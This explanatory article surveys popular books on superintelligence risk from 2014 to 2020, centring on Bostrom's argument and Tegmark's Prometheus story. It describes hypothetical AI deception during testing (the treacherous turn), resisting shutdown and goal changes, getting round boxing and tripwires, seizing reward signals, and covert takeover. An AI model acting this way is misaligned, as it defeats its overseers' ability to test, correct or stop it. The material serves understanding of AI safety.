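# Popular books on superintelligence and AI existential risk, 2014–2020

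## The books, their authors and the ideas behind them

Between 2014 and 2020, several authors wrote books for general readers about the possibility that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and fail to control them. The main ones are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020). All five authors take this possibility seriously, though some devote far more of their books to it than others.

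| Book | First published | Author | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014, Oxford University Press | Nick Bostrom, philosopher at Oxford | A machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the future, so its makers must learn to control it before they build it. |
| *Life 3.0* | 29 August 2017, Knopf | Max Tegmark, physicist at MIT | Technology may produce life that redesigns its own hardware as well as its software, and people should decide now which future they want from it. |
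| *Human Compatible* | 8 October 2019, Viking | Stuart Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley | AI researchers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore defer to them. |
| *The Precipice* | 5 March 2020, Bloomsbury (UK); 24 March 2020, Hachette (US) | Toby Ord, philosopher at Oxford | Reducing the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, from AI and other sources, is the central challenge of our time. |
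| *The Alignment Problem* | October 2020, Norton | Brian Christian, writer on technology | Systems that learn from data already behave in ways their makers did not intend, and the danger grows as people hand them more decisions. |

Of the five, only Russell had spent his career in AI research; he and Peter Norvig wrote the field's leading textbook. Christian came to the subject as a reporter with a background in computer science. He says in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020) that the groundwork took four years and about one hundred interviews with researchers. His book, *The Alignment Problem*, deals largely with systems already in use, such as facial recognition software, which can be wildly inaccurate for people of one race or gender, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Ord covers nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics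 alongside AI. His title refers to a period of heightened danger that began with the first atomic bomb test, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

The authors had ties to each other. Bostrom and Ord were both at Oxford, and the American publisher's page for *The Precipice* carries praise from Tegmark and Russell. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers would be.

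### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already used a similar definition to exclude Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good only at chess. The paper also excluded corporations and the scientific community, because they do many things worse than a single person does and lack the unity of one mind. Nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community", for example. The definition concerns performance alone, so a superintelligence could run on one computer, on a network or even on cultured brain tissue.

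A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to a final goal. For someone saving money to buy a house, saving is an instrumental goal. The house may be one too, if she wants it only to give her children security. When writers in this field say that a machine has a goal or wants something, they mean that it selects its actions by how well they serve some outcome, and they make no claim about feelings.

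Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), an academic history of the subject, uses a looser definition, in which the values may belong to a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice matters because a system perfectly aligned with a dictator would be bad for everyone else. In 2014 Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the task of keeping a superintelligence from acting against human interests. His term is broader because it covers physical and digital restraints as well as the machine's goals.

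An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. An existential catastrophe could also leave everyone alive. One example from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, mentioned in a Kirkus review on Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center* page for the book, is a global surveillance state too powerful for anyone ever to topple.

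### What AI could do in 2014 and in 2020

Two techniques account for most of the progress these authors had in mind. Deep learning uses large amounts of data to train many-layered neural networks, which are programs built from simple connected units. To make a network that recognises cats, a programmer supplies labelled photographs rather than rules about what cats look like, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's answers match the labels. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more frequent. Researchers often combine the two techniques.

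Burden dates the breakthrough to 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up a decades-old idea. When *Superintelligence* appeared two years later, deep networks were the best tool for recognising images, and early systems had learned to play a few Atari video games. Each could do only its own task. Over the next six years, AI systems reached human-level play at most Atari games, then beat a world champion at Go and the world champion team at Dota 2, and made a promising advance in predicting how proteins fold.

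Computing power drove much of this. The computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2012. It grew faster after that, but estimates of the rate differ. Burden gives a doubling time of 3.4 months in the text, while a chart in the same chapter shows 5.7 months until around 2015 and 9.9 months afterwards.

Nearly all of these systems were specialised in 2020. The exception was the large language model, a network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Earlier language models did one job each, such as translation. Users of GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI published in mid-2020, could describe a task in ordinary words and get the same model to add numbers, summarise a text, answer questions or write a poem. Four of the five books were already in print by then, so Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Ord had to reason about general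 machines without an example to study. They drew on a body of theory older than deep learning.

### Where the ideas came from

In 1951, Alan Turing raised the worry that a thinking machine might think better than people do. He wrote that people might keep it subservient by cutting its power at strategic moments, but that humanity would still "feel greatly humbled". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage.

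The statistician I. J. Good made an argument for this worry in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

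Good's reasoning shows that improvement could continue without human designers, but not how fast. If each gain in intelligence were harder to find than the last, the explosion might be slow. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concede that although better AI does better research, the easiest improvements are found first. They still expect a fast rise, partly because spare hardware may have accumulated by the time someone writes the right software. They also argue that humans are probably near the minimum intelligence that a technological civilisation requires, which would leave room for much greater intelligence. Both are plausibility arguments, and the paper contains no measurement that would settle the matter.

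For decades, mainly futurists discussed the idea. The writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for it in 1993 and mentioned human extinction as a possible result, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a beneficial singularity in 2045. Burden recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to civilisation very seriously, placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

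Bostrom's 2003 paper outlines much of the later book's argument. He expected reaching human-level AI to be harder than going from there to superintelligence, which might take days rather than years. He wrote that copying an artificial mind would cost almost nothing, and that such a mind would make its own plans and might not have humanlike motives. His example was a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and resists every attempt to change that goal. Since its intellect and inventions might make a superintelligence unstoppable, its designers would have to give it motives friendly to people from the start. Bostrom did not claim to know when any of this would happen. He argued that nobody had good grounds for calling the chance of it happening within the lifetime of people then alive negligible, and that with so much at stake even a small probability deserved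 attention.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine that makes paperclips would resist people. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He illustrated the argument with a chess robot in a short talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot picks whatever actions are most likely to win it chess games. It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Extra computers and energy would help it win more, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now. It also has a reason to rewrite its own code, because a better program would win more games. But a rewrite that replaced chess with some other goal would mean less chess, so the robot has a reason to protect its original goal.

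The talk includes a mathematical step, which explains why Omohundro expected advanced systems to have such consistent goals in the first place. Imagine an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by its own standards, and a rival could charge it for every leg of the trip. A theorem from economics states that an agent immune to this kind of loss must behave as if it gave each outcome *o* a number *U(o)*, its utility, and then chose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

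EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U(o)*

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Markets and natural selection push people and animals only part of the way towards this ideal, because rivals exploit only the weaknesses they happen to find. A machine that can inspect its code could look for all of its own weaknesses.

Omohundro reasoned about idealised agents and reported no experiment. By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Burden questions the ideal of an agent that maximises a utility function. Humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximise one, so general intelligence cannot require it. It is unclear whether very capable machines would come to do so anyway. Bostrom later built on Omohundro's list for one of the two central theses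 of *Superintelligence*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky approached the problem as one of design. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that at first hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself and later concentrated on the dangers. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how to build an AI that would keep benefiting people after improving itself far past human level. He ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed, because it would fail in the long run. He also discussed a machine that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment to do it. Yudkowsky found some hope in such stories, though sceptics cited them as proof that nobody could define friendliness. He argued that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the machine has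 done wrong, so people already have the relevant judgement, and an AI that fully understood that judgement might not need a perfect definition. In 2004 he proposed that the machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed, but he did not specify how much agreement would be needed.

In a short 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues bring together ideas from Good, Omohundro and Bostrom. They worry that a machine could be indifferent to people, and they dismiss the "robot rebellion" of science fiction. Human survival takes energy and materials that a machine may have other uses for. They add that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence of good goals.

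These writers had early critics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error and quoted its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky online about machines that improve themselves. Their exchange fills most of a long volume published under both names.

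### What was new in 2014

Little in the outline of Bostrom's argument was new, and he was not the first to present it to the public. The documentary maker James Barrat had published a popular book on the subject in 2013. Academic books had also covered it. Yudkowsky (2007) had drafted a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, and by January 2013 Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quoted a description of Yudkowsky's ideas from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Still, anyone who wanted the whole case had to piece it together from conference papers, blog posts and the reports of an institute that described itself as "too small to carry out all the needed research".

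*Superintelligence*, by a professor who directed an Oxford research institute, put the case into a single 328-page volume from a university press. The publisher also wanted general readers, and on its page for the 2016 paperback it promises to explain new concepts and terminology for them. The respected imprint did not make the argument sounder, but it may have made it harder to dismiss as futurism, and the book's length gave critics something definite to attack.

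Several kinds of evidence bear on these books, each suited to different questions. Analysing an argument can establish whether its conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Case histories of real systems prove that a type of failure happens and often reveal its cause, but they are weak evidence of how common it is because an author picks the cases. Reviews record what informed readers found convincing or weak, though praise on a jacket is advertising. Sales figures, citation counts and surveys measure a book's reach, but are a poor way to distinguish readers it persuaded from readers who bought it because they already agreed. Letters, testimony and donation records can connect a book to one person's decision, although people often give neater accounts of their motives in hindsight. The later record of AI is the strictest test of claims about how the technology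 would develop or how trained systems would behave, but it bears only indirectly on claims about superintelligence, which nobody had built by December 2026.

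## The argument of Superintelligence, step by step

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) opens with *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, in which a flock flies off to find an owl egg, hoping to raise an owl that will help build nests. One sparrow protests that they should first learn to tame owls. Two or three birds stay behind to work out how, but they have no owl to practise on and fear that the others will return before they succeed.

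The argument behind the fable takes up much of the book, and Bostrom never sets it out as a numbered list. In order, it goes like this:

1. People could reach superintelligence by several routes, most probably by building AI.
2. A machine that reaches human level could become superintelligent soon afterwards, perhaps within days.
3. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.
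4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so the machine need not care about people. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
5. Agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
6. People consist of useful matter and depend on resources that the machine could put to other uses. Unless its makers take great care over its goals, an existential catastrophe is therefore a plausible default outcome.

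The two theses about goals are philosophical claims, and Bostrom argues for them in detail. The claims about speed and dominance are forecasts, which he supports with mechanisms and comparisons but no measurements. The argument depends most on these forecasts, because people could switch off a machine that had bad goals but no great advantage over them. The conclusion also requires that a superintelligence would probably have a harmful goal, whereas the orthogonality thesis establishes only that it could. Bostrom supports the stronger claim with examples of well-meant goals that end in disaster.

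### Routes to superintelligence

Bostrom considers five routes: AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it as software), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks of people and machines. Having several strengthens the premise, because if one fails, the others remain open. But some are much more promising than others. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises how Bostrom thinks each would respond to further effort. Public health and diet bring steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement takes effect only once the children grow up. Vast effort already goes into organisations, and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year.

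*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, reports that Bostrom calls the advantages of digital minds "enormous". Their owners could copy and edit them, and give them more memory and processors. Speed alone might give them an enormous advantage. In a footnote quoted in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bostrom observes that transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.) A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do about 114 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI concedes that thinking is not always the bottleneck. If a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, even a very fast mind has to wait for someone to build it.

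Bostrom also mentions an argument from economic history but places little weight on it. By Robin Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. Drawing partly on expert surveys, Bostrom claims only that human-level AI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and might come much later. He is bolder about what would follow, suggesting that progress might not even slow down once AI reaches human level.

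### The speed of the takeoff

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not exclude a slow one. Governments could respond to a slow takeoff with new laws and institutions, but a fast one might be over before most people had heard of it.

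His formula for the takeoff is

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and d*I*/d*t* is its rate of change. *O* is optimization power, the effort that goes into making the system smarter. *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. As Grace notes, the equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on how *O* and *R* behave.

Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that *O* equals *I*. Let *I* start at 1 and measure time in years. If recalcitrance stays at 1, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 years. If recalcitrance equals *I*, each gain makes the next one proportionally harder, so d*I*/d*t* = 1 and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance equals 1/*I*, each gain makes the next one easier, so d*I*/d*t* = *I*² and intelligence becomes infinite after one year.

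| Years | *R* = 1, so *I* = e^*t* | *R* = *I*, so *I* = 1 + *t* | *R* = 1/*I*, so *I* = 1/(1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.100 | 1.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 1.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2 | infinite |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11 | no value |

After five weeks the three curves are within about one per cent of each other, so early measurements would hardly help anyone tell them apart. Small differences in recalcitrance also matter a lot. Suppose that *R* equals *I* raised to the power *k*. Intelligence becomes infinite after ten years if *k* is −0.1, but if *k* is +0.1 it has reached 1,024 by then and never becomes infinite.

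Bostrom acknowledges that no real machine could become infinitely intelligent, although one of his illustrative curves reaches infinity after 18 months because optimization power in that example grows faster than intelligence. He adds that recalcitrance would rise as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. MIRI stresses that he describes his equations as "intended for illustration only".

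Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, analyzes a more general version in which outside researchers add a constant amount of effort to the machine's own. Growth is still exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and still approaches a straight line if recalcitrance rises steadily with intelligence. Benthall also notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Without units nobody can measure *R*, so the formula identifies the quantity in dispute but cannot be used to predict whether an explosion will happen. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies nearly the same quantity, "returns on cognitive reinvestment", as the key issue.

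Bostrom therefore argues for speed by giving reasons to expect recalcitrance (*R*) to be low and optimization power (*O*) to rise. Recalcitrance might be low because a project could buy more computers, or because a machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet. It might also drop suddenly if researchers found one last insight when everything else was in place. Optimization power would rise because success attracts money and staff, and it would rise faster after the "crossover", the point beyond which the system itself does most of the work of improving it.

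Grace uses Google to explain why crossover may be hard to reach. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its employees' working time, and this feedback makes its next improvement come only 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Grace, who doubts the argument for a fast takeoff, reconstructs it in ten steps and finds that it seems to use some assumptions Bostrom never states. One is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, and the three cases in the table differ on this point.

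### From a head start to dominance

The claim that one project could become dominant depends on the claim about speed, because the shape of the takeoff determines whether a small lead can become decisive. For example, two projects might follow the same curve, with one 0.1 years (about five weeks) behind the other. If recalcitrance is fixed, the leader is always about 1.1 times as intelligent as its rival. If recalcitrance equals *I*, the ratio shrinks towards 1. If recalcitrance equals 1/*I*, the leader reaches 1,000 while the rival is still at 9.9.

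A machine would also need to turn intelligence into power over the world. Bostrom writes that if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group, summarises the six abilities he thinks would matter in a bid for control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. A machine with only some of these might develop the rest. For example, one that excelled only at AI research could give itself better social skills. This is plausible, but nobody could test it in 2014.

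A slower takeoff might leave many superintelligent systems competing with each other. Bostrom devotes a chapter to this case and does not find it reassuring, because competition from cheap digital workers could push wages below what people need to live on.

### What a superintelligence would want

Bostrom defends both theses about goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper whose title he reused for a chapter of the book. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could apply that skill to curing diseases or to counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

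Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly skilled at planning without realising that counting sand is pointless, though many people feel that a truly intelligent being would realise this. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them. The argument depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, which is fair for Bostrom's purpose because planning skill is what would make the machine dangerous.

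He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns which minds are possible, and engineers will not choose among them at random. To get from what is possible to what is likely, Bostrom adds that it is probably easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This was a conjecture about engineering, and there was no system to test it on.

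Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence starts from Omohundro's reasons why the chess robot would try to survive, protect its goal, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom adds better technology to the list, then qualifies all five. A program that can copy itself may care little whether any one copy survives. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. Extra intelligence may not be worth the resources it takes if an agent has good advisers or a simple life. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

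An agent's incentive to acquire resources also depends on how powerful it is. An agent that faces equally strong rivals, or has no easy way to expand, may not find expansion worth the effort. A superintelligence without rivals could eventually settle much of the observable universe by building and launching a single self-replicating space probe. The thesis is therefore most alarming when the machine already has a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's pi calculator would cooperate with people only until it expected to produce more digits by destroying them.

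### Harmless goals with fatal solutions

Bostrom's best-known examples are of goals that sound sensible or even kind. In what he calls perverse instantiation, the machine does what its makers asked in a way they never intended. *Superintelligence 12*, also from the reading group, gives his example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile. It could tell jokes, but paralysing people's facial muscles into permanent smiles would be more reliable. The machine may know that its makers meant something else, but this gives it no reason to change its goal. Brundage quotes a similar case from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep humans "safe and happy" entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

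In infrastructure profusion, the machine turns everything within reach into equipment for its task. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser from Bostrom's 2003 paper. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that Bostrom devised it to expose the habit of imagining a superintelligence as a particularly clever human. Giving the machine a modest goal may not prevent the problem. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips and maximises its expected utility. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Each further check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. If using resources doesn't lower its utility, it never has a reason to stop building equipment for more checks.

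Yudkowsky's story of a machine that uses up the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis has the same structure. An Alignment Forum entry, *riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, suggests that the idea began with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

Bostrom thinks it might help to have the machine stop once it is, say, 95 per cent sure of success, but many plans would pass that threshold, and the machine would have no particular reason to choose a harmless one. He also describes a failure that would be a moral disaster even if every living person were safe. In what he calls mind crime, a machine simulates people in enough detail for the simulations to have moral standing, then deletes them once it has the information it needs.

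These thought experiments show that a goal can sound safe and still have a catastrophic solution, but not how often real training methods would produce such a goal or whether developers would catch it in time.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's most troubling argument is that testing, which engineers normally use to catch mistakes, might fail for a superintelligence. He makes it with a story, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Over several decades, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a promising general AI in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. It behaves better as its intelligence increases, so they let it out, and this dooms humanity.

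An unsafe AI has reason to imitate a safe one while it is weak, an explanation Yudkowsky and colleagues had already given in 2010. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the AI becomes strong enough to stop cooperating.

Suppose researchers think that a new AI is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If a safe AI always passes their tests and an unsafe one passes one time in ten, a pass raises the probability that the AI is safe from 50 to 91 per cent. But if an unsafe AI understands the tests well enough that it also always passes, the probability stays at 50 per cent no matter how many times the researchers repeat the tests.

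The AI may begin to deceive its makers only after it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable. Once it is intelligent enough, it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea if it is not yet strong enough to act on it without being stopped. In another variation, an AI does not mind being shut down because it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in a reassuring way so that they trust the next version more.

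The argument takes away one reason for thinking that an AI is safe, but it is not evidence that any particular AI is unsafe. An awkward consequence is that a sufficiently suspicious person could discount any amount of good behaviour. Because the argument is about behaviour, a reliable way to read a machine's goals from its inner workings would largely answer it.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

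Bostrom asks whether some systems would be safer than others, such as an oracle, which only answers questions. Engineers could isolate an oracle more easily than a machine that acts in the world, but its answers would still influence the people who read them, and whoever owned it would gain enormous power. Brundage reports that Bostrom finds most approaches to safety that have intuitive appeal surprisingly dangerous.

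A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, whereas a sovereign pursues a broad aim in the world without waiting for orders. Bostrom thinks the difference in safety is smaller than it seems, even though a genie's owner can stop giving commands. A genie that followed its commands literally could do irreversible harm with the first one, and building one that reliably understood and respected its owner's intentions would require solving most of the problem that makes a sovereign dangerous.

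A tool is software with no goals of its own, like a map application that suggests a route for the user to drive. Bostrom doubts that very powerful software would remain a mere tool. To solve problems that its programmers can't, a program has to search through a vast number of possible solutions, and the one that best meets its formal criterion might be harmful in a way nobody foresaw. The search might also involve so much planning that the program began to behave like an agent. In that case, he suggests, it could be safer to build an agent on purpose.

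### Two families of remedy

Bostrom divides solutions to the control problem into two families. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and he describes four methods:

- Boxing shuts the machine off from the outside world, but it must communicate with someone to be of any use, and it might persuade that person to let it out.
- Incentive methods make cooperation pay, for example through rewards that its makers control. They work only while the makers keep that control.
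- Stunting restricts its intelligence or its information. A machine stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a clever one may work out what its makers hid.
- Tripwires are automatic checks that shut the machine down at signs of danger, provided it has not noticed them.

All four methods depend on people outwitting a machine more ingenious than they are. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, explains that Bostrom considers them unreliable because a superintelligence would probably see ways to influence the world that people do not. He regards them as useful precautions during development, but for lasting safety he relies on the other family of methods, motivation selection, which means choosing the machine's goals.

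The most direct way to shape a machine's motives is to write down its goals or rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the familiar example, and they immediately face the problem of perverse instantiation. Another way is to give the machine modest goals, such as answering questions while affecting the world as little as possible. A third is to increase the intelligence of a mind that already has decent motives, such as an emulated human brain, though Bostrom warns that copying or enhancing a brain could corrupt its values. The last is indirect normativity, in which people specify a process for discovering good values and the machine carries it out.

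### Getting values into a machine

Even people who agreed on the right values would have to get them into the machine, a task Bostrom calls value loading. The timing is difficult because a primitive AI can't understand a concept like human happiness, and by the time an AI might understand it well, it would already have some other goal and a reason to protect it.

Bostrom considers several proposals for giving an AI human values. Programmers can't write these values in code, because they would have to define "happiness" or "justice" in terms a computer can process, and philosophers have not managed to define them even in ordinary language. Artificial evolution could produce machines that pass a formal test of good values, but some might pass without having those values. A sufficiently clever machine trained by reinforcement learning could seize control of the reward signal instead of doing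 its job. Programmers might give a young AI simple temporary goals and replace them once it can represent better ones, provided it does not resist the replacement.

He finds value learning more promising. Suppose someone writes down a set of values and seals the page in an envelope. The AI has never seen the page, but its final goal is to do whatever the page describes. It has to estimate the contents from evidence such as what people say and do. As it learns more, its estimate improves while its final goal stays the same, so it has no reason to fight a correction that gives it better information about the page. However, it must not be able to satisfy its goal by changing what is in the envelope. MIRI notes that Bostrom considers it critical for the goal to refer to "an object at a particular time", so that rewriting the page later would achieve nothing. He does not explain how to express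 "the values in the envelope" in a real program, or how a machine should infer values from people who often act against their own values.

Indirect normativity addresses which values a superintelligence should have. People in earlier centuries held moral views that now seem appalling, and present views probably contain errors as serious. A superintelligence that enforced present views would make those errors permanent. Bostrom's main example is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that it follow the wishes people would have if they were better informed. He also considers telling it to do whatever is morally right, which might be very bad for humans, and a milder version in which it follows people's idealised wishes within the limits of what is morally permissible. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* explains that a machine in doubt would either make an educated guess or carry out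 a controlled shutdown. The reviewer also points out that people would have only the machine's word that it had estimated their wishes correctly. The treacherous turn is therefore as much a problem for this remedy as for any other. Brundage judges that none of the better proposals was detailed enough to implement soon.

Since no method was ready, Bostrom also cares about the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development says that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce existential risk. How to apply it is less clear. He considers the argument that people will prepare seriously only when a large effort to build superintelligence is under way, so starting early would leave more time for preparation, but it would also make superintelligence arrive sooner. He recommends work on the control problem, cooperation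 between rival projects and a shared commitment to develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage agrees with these aims but finds few concrete suggestions for achieving them in a competitive market.

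## Life 3.0 and its scenarios

Bostrom focuses mostly on how people could lose control of a superintelligence. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which came out three years later, repeats much of that argument and then asks which future people would choose. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons.

His title comes from a division of life into three stages. He defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. The definition is deliberately broad. *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from the book in *Scientific American*, explains that requiring cells might rule out intelligent machines and extraterrestrials. A living thing's hardware is its body, and its software is the information that determines its behaviour. The stages in *Life 3.0* differ in what a being can redesign during its lifetime.

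- Life 1.0 can redesign neither. Another excerpt, on the website of the radio programme Science Friday, describes bacteria that measure the sugar around them and change direction when the level falls. No bacterium can learn a better rule. Evolution has to supply one.
- Life 2.0 can redesign much of its software but not its hardware. People are the example, since they can learn French but can't grow a larger brain.
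- Life 3.0 can redesign both. It does not exist yet.

The boundaries between stages are loose, and Tegmark allows that someone with an artificial knee might count as Life 2.1. In his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book is mainly about the older idea of an AI that rewrites its own software, and has little to do with redesigning hardware.

### Why the material might not matter

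Machines can reach the third stage only if intelligence does not require biological matter. In *Substrate-Independence*, Tegmark (2017) notes that physicists can work out how a wave behaves without knowing what substance it travels through, and he thinks computation is similarly independent of its material.

The book supports this with two results from computer science. The first concerns the NAND gate, a component that outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. A NAND gate that receives the same signal at both inputs computes NOT. Adding a NOT after a NAND gate gives AND, and adding a NOT before each of its inputs gives OR. Enough NAND gates can therefore compute anything that a table of inputs and outputs can describe, whatever the gates are made of. The second result, from Turing, is that any computer that can perform a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other computer,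 given unlimited time and memory.

If thinking is computation, silicon could in principle do it. The results do not establish that thinking is computation, and they allow "unlimited time", whereas a simulation that took a million years would pose no practical threat. Tegmark further concludes that intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review in New Left Review, Impett replies that an AI researcher can accept Turing's proof and still doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter instead of by touching things. GPT-3, which learned from text, later weakened this doubt for language tasks but did much less to resolve it for physical skills.

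### The Omega Team

Life 3.0 (Tegmark, 2017) opens with a short story that makes an AI takeover concrete. The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, has built an AI called Prometheus. The team accepts Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, so it has made Prometheus exceptionally good at one task, programming AI systems. When Prometheus is launched at nine on a Friday morning, it is slightly worse at this work than the team but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign by ten, the fifth version far exceeds the team's benchmarks by two in the afternoon, and the tenth is ready by nightfall. Because Prometheus starts with an advantage only in speed, it reaches superhuman ability only if improvements stay easy to find, or in Bostrom's terms, if recalcitrance stays low.

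The team then makes money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Prometheus can do about half the types of job acceptably well, and each dollar the team spends on cloud computing earns more than two. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is making about a million dollars a day, then stops expanding for fear of attracting attention. The scheme requires only human-level ability, at less than half the usual price, and thousands of accounts in invented names.

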